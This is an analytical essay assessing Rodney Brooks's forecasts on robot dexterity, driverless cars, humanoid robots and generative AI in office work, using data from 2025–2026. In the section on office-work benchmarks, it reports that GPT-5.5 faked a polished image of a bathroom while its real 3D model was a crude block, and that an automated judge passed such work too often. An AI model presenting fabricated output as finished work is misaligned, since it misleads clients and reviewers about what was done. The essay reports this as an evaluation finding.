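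Generalist released videos of long runs without human help: 86 T-shirts, more than 200 vacuums, 200 boxes and 1,800 sets of blocks. Such runs are better evidence of reliability than a single clip. If a run of 200 successes is a fair sample, the failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent, since a robot that failed more often would complete such a run less than one time in twenty. For 1,800 successes, the limit is about 0.17 percent. But the company chose which runs to publish, and "without intervention" could include runs in which the robot fumbled and corrected itself.

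GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, counting only the folding, while earlier models took about 34. It packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds. At 12.1 seconds per box, a robot could fold nearly 300 boxes an hour, and a 1 percent failure rate would spoil about three of them. Some customers could accept that, while others would need a person standing by. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs require higher success rates or more speed, and that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 percent on every task the company has tried.

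### New objects, tasks and robots

A robot that folds the same kind of box all day has a narrow skill. Brooks complains that videos of robot hands usually show one task and that the skill doesn't carry over to others. Even after the results on his chores, Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

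Companies had begun to work on this before Brooks's essay appeared. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), published thirteen days earlier, presents a model meant for places and objects that are new to it. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person told it what to do at each step. The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to prompt the robot, which let it do the task without a person's help. When they searched the training data for air fryers, they found two recordings in which a robot closed one, plus some related material from a public dataset.

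The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. The Decoder reports a success rate of 80 percent. The company also asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts with the same arms by remote control, and they did about as well. Like the model, they had practised on a smaller robot, but they had never folded shirts with these arms. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the people who recorded the original demonstrations had often tilted the gripper. This difference is evidence against the idea that imitation produces only copies of recorded motions.

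Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported faster learning in August 2026. Engineers showed the model one 3-to-12-second demonstration of a new task, and the robot then tried the task without further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average was 83 percent. The tasks are short and simple, and the company does not say how many trials it ran.

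Some of the robot's behaviour went beyond the demonstrations. It was shown five minutes of examples in which a person swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When engineers gave it a banana instead, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. These examples were selected, but they show the kind of flexibility that Brooks said such systems lacked.

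If these results hold up outside the companies, they weaken Holson's estimate of what generality requires. Physical Intelligence needed up to nine hours of data for most of his chores in December 2025, and eight months later Generalist needed five minutes of data for an easier set. The easier chores explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it.

### How far more data will take them

Robot companies hope that performance will grow predictably with data, as it did for language models. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported such a pattern. The company trained copies of a model on different amounts of general data, then trained each copy further on the same sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

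L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of general data, L is the error, and D_c and α are constants that the researchers fit to each set of tasks. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, so every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, for example, the error would keep falling, but each cut of about 21 percent would require ten times as much data as the one before.

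A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, since one badly placed finger can ruin an otherwise correct task. Generalist therefore also tested the models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model they were watching. Success rates rose with the amount of general data. The smallest models, with a billion weights, stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the variety and quality of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

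Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is less hopeful about this route. In 2025 he estimated the gap between robots and language models at 100,000 years of data, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 200 words a minute without a break would read about 10 trillion words in that time. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work.

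Generalist took the opposite view in its GEN-0 post, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company then had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had more than 57 years of data. At 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, so the claim is premature if robots need as many hours as language models do.

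It isn't clear that robots need as many hours of data as Goldberg estimates. An hour of reading provides about 12,000 words. An hour of handling objects provides continuous video and, at the 100 movements per second that GEN-1.5 produces, about 360,000 movements. Many of those are repetitive, so a movement shouldn't count as much as a word, but hours are still a poor unit for comparing the two. GEN-1 also reached a 99 percent success rate on its simple jobs with less than a thousandth of the data in Goldberg's estimate. The estimate may still be relevant to a robot that can do anything a person can, but nobody knows how much data that would take.

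Video of people could fill part of the gap, and recent studies support Figure and Tesla's approach more than Brooks expected. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots with many-jointed hands improved steadily as the researchers added first-person video of people with detailed hand tracking. *EgoStudy* (2026) cites work in which carefully selected human demonstrations prepared robots for new tasks better than an equal amount of robot data did. It adds that differences between human and robot movement can limit what carries over, even when the hand tracking is accurate.

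Those differences seem to matter most for delicate work. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) trained a humanoid on a mixture of robot and human demonstrations and varied the number of human ones from 0 to 300. Results on four tasks improved as that number grew. For carrying a pillow, which requires only a rough grasp, the best mixture had two human demonstrations for every robot one. For moving a toy or putting goods in a shopping cart, the best mixture had two robot demonstrations for every human one. This fits a moderate version of Brooks's argument, in which recordings of people help with the general shape of a task but help less with the final contact between fingers and object.

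Developers can also generate data by computer. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1.5 model on artificial recordings of robots performing twelve kinds of action that were missing from its demonstrations. The model succeeded 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the previous version. In a related test with 50 artificial recordings for each action, NVIDIA reports success rates ranging from 90 percent for pressing a button to 20 percent for lighting a candle and 15 percent for moving a computer mouse. These rates are far below what robots achieve with real demonstrations, though nobody had demonstrated these actions to the robots.

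### Adding touch

Some developers have reached the same conclusion as Brooks and are giving their robots a sense of touch, including Figure, which Brooks had singled out for relying on video. In early 2026 the company introduced Helix 02, which uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Figure's description of a four-minute task in which the robot walked around a room and performed 61 actions without human control. The description includes no success rate. Figure added the palm cameras and the touch sensors together, so the demonstration can't show how much either helped.

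To find that out, researchers would have to train the same robot on the same task twice, once with touch sensors and once without, and run each version many times. The result would depend largely on the task. A wrist camera clearly shows a knife pressing into bread, but it shows much less when the fingers cover the object, when both surfaces are too hard to bend, or when the object is inside a pocket. Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot should find keys in a pocket. He also says that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less developed than cameras, which gives companies a practical reason to see how much robots can do without touch.

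Brooks admires an experiment by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that tries to record better data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand mounted parallel to their own, about ten centimetres away. When they move their fingers, the robot's fingers move too, and sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks first wrote that the glove reproduced those sensations on the wearer's skin. After a reader's question led him to check with Agrawal, he corrected this to say that the wearer feels only the resistance at the joints. The experiment still pairs each movement with a record of contact, which ordinary video can't do.

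Holson has meanwhile published a list of fifteen harder chores, including catching an egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, turning to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand, and putting a cover on a duvet. Several require speed or force as well as precision. He writes that today's robots have roughly the dexterity of a three-year-old. Robots at the humanoid games in Beijing in August 2026 broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as driving nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress — but hurdles remain* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the practical events the real test of whether humanoids are becoming useful. He thinks the hardest part for a robot is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

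## Driverless cars and humanoid robots in service

A robot that works well in its maker's building may still be years from working for a customer. In the essay, Brooks writes that physical systems take "decades to deploy" at scale even when they need no new infrastructure, and he gives driverless cars as his only example. The cars took decades to reach paying passengers, but their use then grew 25-fold in two years. Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. Their makers sold more than 10,000 in 2025, but few of the robots seem to do regular paid work.

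### From the autobahn to paying passengers

Brooks gives two starting dates for driverless cars. In the essay, he places the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns's first drives on the autobahns near Munich 22 years before his own 2012 ride, which would be 1990. In an August 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls hearing a talk about such a car in 1987. He thinks few people considered the idea practical until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars on mock city streets.

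Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Its driverless taxis began carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a small scale, in 2024. The Phoenix service began 33 years after the talk Brooks heard and eight years after his ride.

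eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, the month before the essay appeared. eWeek projected that at that rate Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026, but Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) puts the figure at just over half a million. Rides grew more than fivefold a year before the essay and have grown by about 55 percent a year since. The eWeek forecast is a small example of the exponentialism that Brooks complains about.

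| Measure | Around the time of the essay | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per week | 250,000 (April 2025) | More than 500,000 (November) |
| US cities with service | 4 (May 2025) | 15 (November) |
| Driverless miles to date | 96 million (June 2025) | 271 million (June) |
| Vehicles | 1,500 (May 2025) | About 4,000 licensed in San Francisco (August) |

The two vehicle figures come from Brooks and don't measure quite the same thing, since a licence for 4,000 cars doesn't mean that all of them are on the road. Sources also count cities differently. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) gives 14 in September, and two months later others reported 15, or 13 "operating areas". On any of these counts, the "handful of US cities" in the essay has roughly tripled in a year and a half. (Brooks had forecast that 50 big cities would not have such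 services before 2028.)

### What a demonstration can't show

The crash figures help to explain the long wait between Brooks's ride and a public service. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A safe 20-mile demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver, because even a dangerous car would usually complete it safely.

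If a car's true crash rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is

P(no crash) = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So a car needs roughly 800,000 miles without an injury crash before anyone can be confident that it does better than people. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, at 0.21 per million miles for human drivers. The car would need about 14 million miles without one to support the same conclusion about serious injuries. A car that does have crashes needs more miles.

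Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare them with human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than Waymo's estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo raised its estimate for human drivers to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

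For *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the insurers' institute independently read the crash reports for a smaller set of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The result is based on 64 crashes and varies between cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also found that the driverless cars were rarely the vehicle that struck the other or the main cause of the crash.

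The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. The effect is substantial, since Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. But the number of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag goes off depends much less on how many people are in the car, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer of those too. The cars are very probably safer than human drivers on city streets.

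Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble lately. It withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and later resumed the service. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned it from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market but continued its service on ordinary streets.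 By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Brooks's 2012 ride was on Route 101. Fourteen years later, after hundreds of millions of driverless miles, the company had just stopped taking passengers onto that road. Freeways are easy to drive on most of the time, so a demonstration there shows the easy driving. A car may not meet a construction crew or police roadblock on any given trip, but a large fleet meets them every day.

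### The people behind the driverless cars

Brooks doesn't accept that these cars drive themselves in the sense people meant in 2018. In a July 2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he says three groups of people keep the service going. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to turn left instead of right. Gig workers who find jobs through an app called Honk are paid around $20 a time to go out and fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

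Brooks describes a likely example of remote guidance on his steep street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked toward it until it backed off. It then sat still for a while, turned partway round, paused, and drove back up the hill. He infers that a remote worker had told it where to go.

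Waymo has confirmed that its cars depend on such help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. The company later explained, in a passage Brooks quotes, that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but may first request "a confirmation check". They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and Waymo suspended the service. It described the checks as a precaution from its early days and promised an update that would let the cars act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks sees the update as removing a safety feature because the company had too few people to support it, which is compatible with Waymo's account.

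How much this help costs depends on how often the cars request it. Brooks says the companies don't advertise the rate but that people believe it is once every few miles. Suppose a car requests help every five miles and a worker spends 20 seconds on each request. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would make about 800,000 requests. Handling them would take about 4,400 hours, or the working week of about 110 people. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would need about 267,000 hours to cover the same distance, or the working week of about 6,700 people.

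The actual number of remote staff would have to be higher, because people wait between requests and the company needs spare workers for busy times. It had too few during the power cut. Waymo also pays people to clean, charge and tow the cars. Still, with remote help at anything like this rate, it would keep most of what it saves on drivers' wages. Brooks is right that the service isn't what companies promised in 2018, but passengers can use it much as he expected them to use the promised service.

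It is less clear whether Waymo makes money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other ventures, so Waymo's own result could be better or worse.

### Decades, or a long delay and then a rush

Whether this history fits Brooks's "decades" depends on what counts as wide use. Driverless taxis became available to riders in San Francisco about ten years after Brooks's ride, but they still account for very little of the country's driving. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 4 million miles a week are less than one in every 10,000 of those. If Waymo kept growing at 55 percent a year, it would need more than ten years to expand a hundredfold, and would then account for well under 1 percent of all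 driving. Measured by share of all driving, Brooks's timescale looks right, even if growth speeds up considerably.

Brooks's explanation is less convincing. He uses driverless cars to show that physical systems are slow to deploy, but developers spent most of the delay making the software handle rare events and proving that it could. Manufacturing didn't hold the cars up, because carmakers already built millions a year and Waymo adds sensors and computers to ordinary ones.

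Brooks gives a similar example, loop closing, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, a post from April 2025. He and a group in Toulouse came up with the idea independently in 1985. As a robot moves around and maps its surroundings, its estimate of its own position gradually drifts. When it recognises a place it has already been, it can calculate the drift and correct the positions it recorded along the way. Researchers needed about thirty years to make this practical, and Brooks's own company's robots now depend on it. But loop closing is an algorithm, so it had to wait for better mathematics and cheaper computing rather than for factories.

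The cause of the delay matters for humanoids. Better AI can do little to shorten the delay if it comes mostly from building factories and supply chains. If it comes from making software reliable, faster progress in AI could shorten it a lot, although the robots would still need enough hours in service to show that they are reliable.

The rule's starting date is also unclear. In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks traces humanoids back to WABOT-1, which Waseda University in Tokyo built in the early 1970s. Honda showed its walking robot ASIMO in 2000. If the period starts with the first demonstration, humanoids have already had their decades, and the rule gives no reason to think they won't spread in the next few years. If it starts with the first demonstration good enough to count, people can disagree about whether that has happened yet.

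Some machines spread quickly once they work. Brooks admits that he did not foresee the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose cumulative total of flights grew by 38 percent a year, from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026. A better rule than "decades" might be that a machine takes a long and unpredictable time to become reliable but can then spread quickly. If so, the current reliability of humanoids would be more informative than the history of driverless cars.

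### Humanoid sales and buyers

Estimates of how many humanoids companies sell vary a good deal. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000. It attributed more than 5,000 to AgiBot, about 4,200 to Unitree and about 1,000 to UBTech, all Chinese companies, and around 150 each to the American companies Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics. Unitree reported a total of over 5,500 for the year, almost a third higher than Omdia's estimate for the company.

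Sales are a poor guide to how much work humanoids do, because many buyers don't want the robot to do a job. Most of Unitree's humanoid revenue comes from research and education, and other customers use the robots for performances, exhibitions and greeting visitors. A university's purchase of a G1 to study walking isn't evidence that a humanoid can replace a warehouse worker.

In one of the more detailed accounts of factory work, Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had worked ten-hour weekday shifts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them for welding. It said they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, an average of about one every 50 seconds. The work is repetitive and done in a fixed place, but BMW needs it done.

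Brooks compares Figure's robots with one of his old company's Sawyer robots, a single arm without legs. It shut down in an Oregon factory in late 2025 with 35,236 hours on its clock, about 28 times Figure's total. The mathematics of rare crashes also applies to robot injuries. Even if Figure's robots never hurt anyone in 1,250 hours, that would rule out only an injury rate above about one in 420 hours, or nearly five a year for a robot that works a person's normal hours.

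Agility's Digit has a longer record in warehouses. It began moving bins for the logistics company GXO in Georgia in 2024, and by November 2025 Agility said it had moved more than 100,000. A person moving one bin every 15 seconds would need about 420 hours, or ten working weeks, to move 100,000. UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its factory humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes.

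The best-known humanoid robot for the home is 1X's NEO. Its remote operators also teach it new tasks, according to the New York Times profile that Robust AI reposts. A remote worker can tell a Waymo car to turn left in a few seconds and then help another car, but one who folds laundry through a robot is occupied until the laundry is folded. Makers rarely disclose what share of a robot's working time involves an operator, although that share largely determines whether the robot saves any labour.

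### Targets and deliveries

Tesla is the clearest example of a missed target. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year. He doubted it would build that many, but was confident that it would build several thousand and that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way.

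An older example is parcel delivery. In 2019 Ford and Agility released a video of an early Digit climbing out of a van and carrying a package up three steps to a front door. Brooks said in July 2026 that robots were not much closer to doing this in ordinary neighbourhoods. Agility found paying work for Digit in warehouses instead, where the floor is flat and the bins are similar. Waymo also limited where it operated, starting in a few districts of a few cities, but unlike Agility it kept its original task.

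Some makers have become more cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal story from 25 December 2025 headlined "Even the Companies Making Humanoid Robots Think They’re Overhyped". Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told the paper that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, saying both were the right idea without the technology to support it. The Newton's successors became popular worldwide about fifteen years later.

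### Brooks's twelve objections

In January 2026 Brooks listed twelve things he said a person must accept to believe the promises of many humanoid companies. Several were already wrong or exaggerated when he published the list.

| Objection | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Humanoids have shown no practical work | Wrong when he wrote it |
| 2. They grasp too slowly, usually with a pinch | Mostly holds |
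| 3. They have not shown human-like use of many fingers | Mostly holds |
| 4. People remotely control all in-person demonstrations of handling | Too sweeping |
| 5. All plans for homes rely on remote operators | Holds for 1X's NEO, at least for some tasks |
| 6. They are unsafe to stand near when walking | Holds for full-size robots |
| 7. They can't get up after a fall | Wrong when he wrote it |
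| 8. Their batteries last minutes, not hours | Exaggerated |
| 9. They can't recharge themselves | Wrong when he wrote it |
| 10. They can't physically support an elderly person | Holds |
| 11. Chief executives promise nearly everything, and the robots do none of it | The gap is real, but "none" is wrong |
| 12. The promised pace of adoption has no precedent | The forecast is implausible, but there is a precedent |

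The first four objections concern work and hands. Figure's and Agility's robots had both done practical work before January 2026, and Agility's Digit moves bins in customers' buildings without an operator steering it. Brooks could fairly say that the work is narrow. His objection about fingers is stronger. He wants to see a robot find things it can't see, or handle several small objects in one hand, and the impressive results since then mostly come from arms with pincers.

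Brooks's objections to the hardware have held up worst. In 2025, researchers published methods that let Unitree's G1 stand up from lying on its back or front, and that July UBTech showed a factory humanoid changing its own battery. Makers commonly advertise two to five hours of battery life. Heavy work shortens that, and a G1 carrying a load has to stop much sooner to let its motors cool, but "minutes" is not a fair description of the whole field. These objections were also the easiest for engineers to resolve, and resolving them does not make a humanoid useful unless it has a job to do.

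Care of the elderly, by contrast, matters a great deal, but robots have made little progress in it. To help someone out of bed or onto a toilet, a robot must support part of their weight and react at once if they slip. In July 2026 Brooks said he had not seen a demonstration of a robot doing even one such task reliably. He called this a shame, since many people now in middle age will have nobody to look after them.

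The last objection is about the speed of adoption. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 percent of American households by 2030, and says no technology "has ever come close to scaling at that rate". To reach that level, about 13 million robots, worldwide sales would have to almost quadruple every year for five years from Omdia's figure of 13,000 in 2025, and every robot would have to go to an American home. Such growth is very hard to believe, given how little the robots can do in homes.

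But the historical claim is false. About 8,000 American households had a television in 1946, and nearly 4 million, or 9 percent, had one in 1950. That growth is slightly faster than the humanoid forecast requires. Inventors first demonstrated television in the 1920s, and for about twenty years, including a world war, it remained a promising technology that hardly anybody owned. By 1946 a set did what its buyers wanted as soon as they plugged it in. Machines can spread as quickly as the forecast requires, but the forecast fails because no humanoid on sale yet does what its buyers want from the first day.

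### Why Brooks keeps three metres away

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because of its weight and the way it keeps its balance. He says he was once much too close to a Digit when it fell, and he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

If a designer makes a robot s times as large in every direction, its volume and mass grow by s³. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and at the same speed its limbs carry eight times the energy. For a simple topple it is worse than Brooks says. The energy released is

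E = m × g × h

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the distance the centre of mass falls. Since h also doubles, the energy grows by s⁴, or sixteen times. People who have stood beside a child-sized humanoid and felt safe have therefore learned little about an adult-sized one.

Makers can avoid part of this by building tall robots light. Unitree's H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, while a G1 enlarged to the same height would weigh nearly 90. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a toppling H1 releases roughly 415 joules, less than twice as much as a G1. That is still as much energy as a 5-kilogram box releases when dropped from more than eight metres. Brooks notes, however, that a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person.

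Balance adds a second source of energy. Most humanoids, he says, use some version of a method based on the zero-moment point, often with reinforcement learning on top. In a simplified model, this point lies at

p = x − (h/g) × a

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, h is now its height above the ground, and a is its horizontal acceleration. As long as p stays inside the area covered by the feet, the robot won't tip. When a push moves p towards the edge, the controller has to accelerate the body or make the robot take a step, using powerful motors and stiff joints. Normally the legs push against the ground and get rid of the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot loses its footing, the legs have nothing to push against and can swing fast into whatever is nearby. People have springier bodies, which store energy in the tendons for the next step.

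Three metres is a sensible margin, though Brooks doesn't derive it. A 1.8-metre robot that topples with an arm stretched out could reach a little over two metres, and it might stumble a step first.

The usual safety measure for industrial robots, a red stop button that cuts power to the motors, makes this problem worse because a balancing robot falls over without power. Brooks's company met a milder version with Baxter, whose heavy arms could have dropped on someone when the power was cut. As the arms fell, they turned the unpowered motors, and the engineers used the current this generated to slow the arms. Brooks thinks a similar method might exist for walking robots but says somebody still has to invent it. A driverless car, by contrast, can stop when it doesn't know what to do, which may block a junction but seldom hurts anyone.

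For now, companies can keep humanoids and people apart. A commenter who appears to speak for Agility replied to Brooks that safety authorities already accept robots in a workcell, an area that people can't enter while the machine is running. The commenter added that work was under way to extend the industrial safety standards to humanoids. One such effort began in 2025, when committees started drafting ISO 25785-1, an international standard for robots that must actively keep their balance.

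A workcell suits a job like loading sheet metal, but it removes much of the reason for a human shape. Companies want humanoids because they could use the same aisles, stairs and kitchens as people, at the same time. If the robot needs its own fenced area, the customer might as well install wheels and a fixed arm. In the autumn 2025 exchange, the commenter described a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave the workcell in a factory by autumn 2027, and called the plan conservative. Brooks replied that he doubted it would happen on that schedule.

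## Studies of generative AI in office work

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so generative AI should spread much faster than humanoids. Brooks nevertheless thinks the promise of "plentiful low cost white collar labor" will take longer to come true than its promoters imagine. (Elsewhere he has allowed software about 20 years to spread.)

Whether Brooks is right depends heavily on the measure used. People adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In trials it has saved some workers time, though often less than they believed. Employers have attributed few layoffs to it so far, but it may already be making first office jobs harder for young people to get.

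### How fast people started using it

Early adoption figures were available when Brooks wrote his essay. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Nearly 40 percent of those aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20 percent adoption two years after its commercial launch, and personal computers took three years to reach the same level. But only 9 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs every working day.

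*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025 and that more than 70 percent of their messages were unrelated to work. More than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

Anyone who expected chatbots to come into widespread use within a year or two was right, but Brooks can reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is not white-collar labour. OpenAI researchers accept a similar point in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They write that electricity and computers took years or decades to change the whole economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change too. They conclude that adoption figures lag behind what a technology can do, and that it is better to test the models on work directly.

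### Tests on real work tasks

Two tests of AI on office work give very different impressions. In the first, *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each came with the brief, the input files and the finished work. The researchers gave the brief and files to AI agents, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

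The second test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied.

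| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical product | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (September 2025) |
| Latest score against people | 15.8% (July 2026) | 84.9% (April 2026) |

At launch, the agents often failed the freelance projects in crude ways, such as delivering corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The projects that the best agent, Manus, completed successfully were mostly cheap and together made up 1.2 percent of the value of the whole set.

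Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record more than sixfold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The figure first reported was 16.1 percent, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Part of the gain came from a better setup. The original spending limit was $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent. Better models therefore probably account for much of the rise.

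The 15.8 percent figure is also probably out of date. Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its measures of professional work, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 41.4 percent. Nobody seems to have published a Remote Labor Index score for Astra.

Even so, a model that succeeds on about one project in six may not be cheap labour. The freelancers' projects cost $633 on average. If a client tries Fable 5 first on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, each attempt saves an average of 0.158 × $633, or about $100, in freelancers' fees. A client who spends the full $150 on each attempt would lose money, even before paying anyone to check the results. But many attempts would cost less, and a sensible client would try the model only on the kinds of work it does well. The successes in the first round included sound effects, logos, reports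 and interactive charts.

Clients can't yet rely on another model to check AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured block. A judge has to open the design file to notice the mismatch, and current models are poor at operating that kind of software.

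The GDPval scores look much better, but the test leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The model gets all the information it needs at the start and produces one finished product, without having to find out what a client wants or revise a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. They also acknowledge that experts may sometimes have recognised a model's work by its style. The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so a model's win over a professional partly reflects the judge's taste.

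OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent when it released the model. The research company Artificial Analysis has since tested newer models on the same kind of task, but it ranks them against each other, so its results don't show how the models compare with people.

### How checking limits the savings

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than professionals. The comparison counts only computing time and the price of using the model, as the company says. Someone also has to read the work and redo it if it is bad. If a professional tries the model once and does the task personally when the result is unusable, the expected time is

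T = R + (1 − p) × H

Here R is the time needed to review the model's work, H is the time the task takes without AI, and p is the chance that the result is usable. If H is 7 hours, R is one hour, and p is taken to be the share of wins and ties, the professional would need about 4.7 hours with the best model of September 2025, working 1.5 times as fast as alone. With GPT-5.5, the professional would need about 2.1 hours, working 3.4 times as fast. If checking each result still took an hour, a perfect model would make the professional only seven times as fast.

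These figures assume that the reviewer catches every bad result, which is probably optimistic. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's explanations could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Professionals reviewing work in their own field should do better, but may need more than an hour.

The calculation partly supports Brooks. Having staff finish these tasks in a third of the time would disappoint employers who expected labour at a hundredth of the price, but most employers would be very happy with it.

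### Trials with software developers

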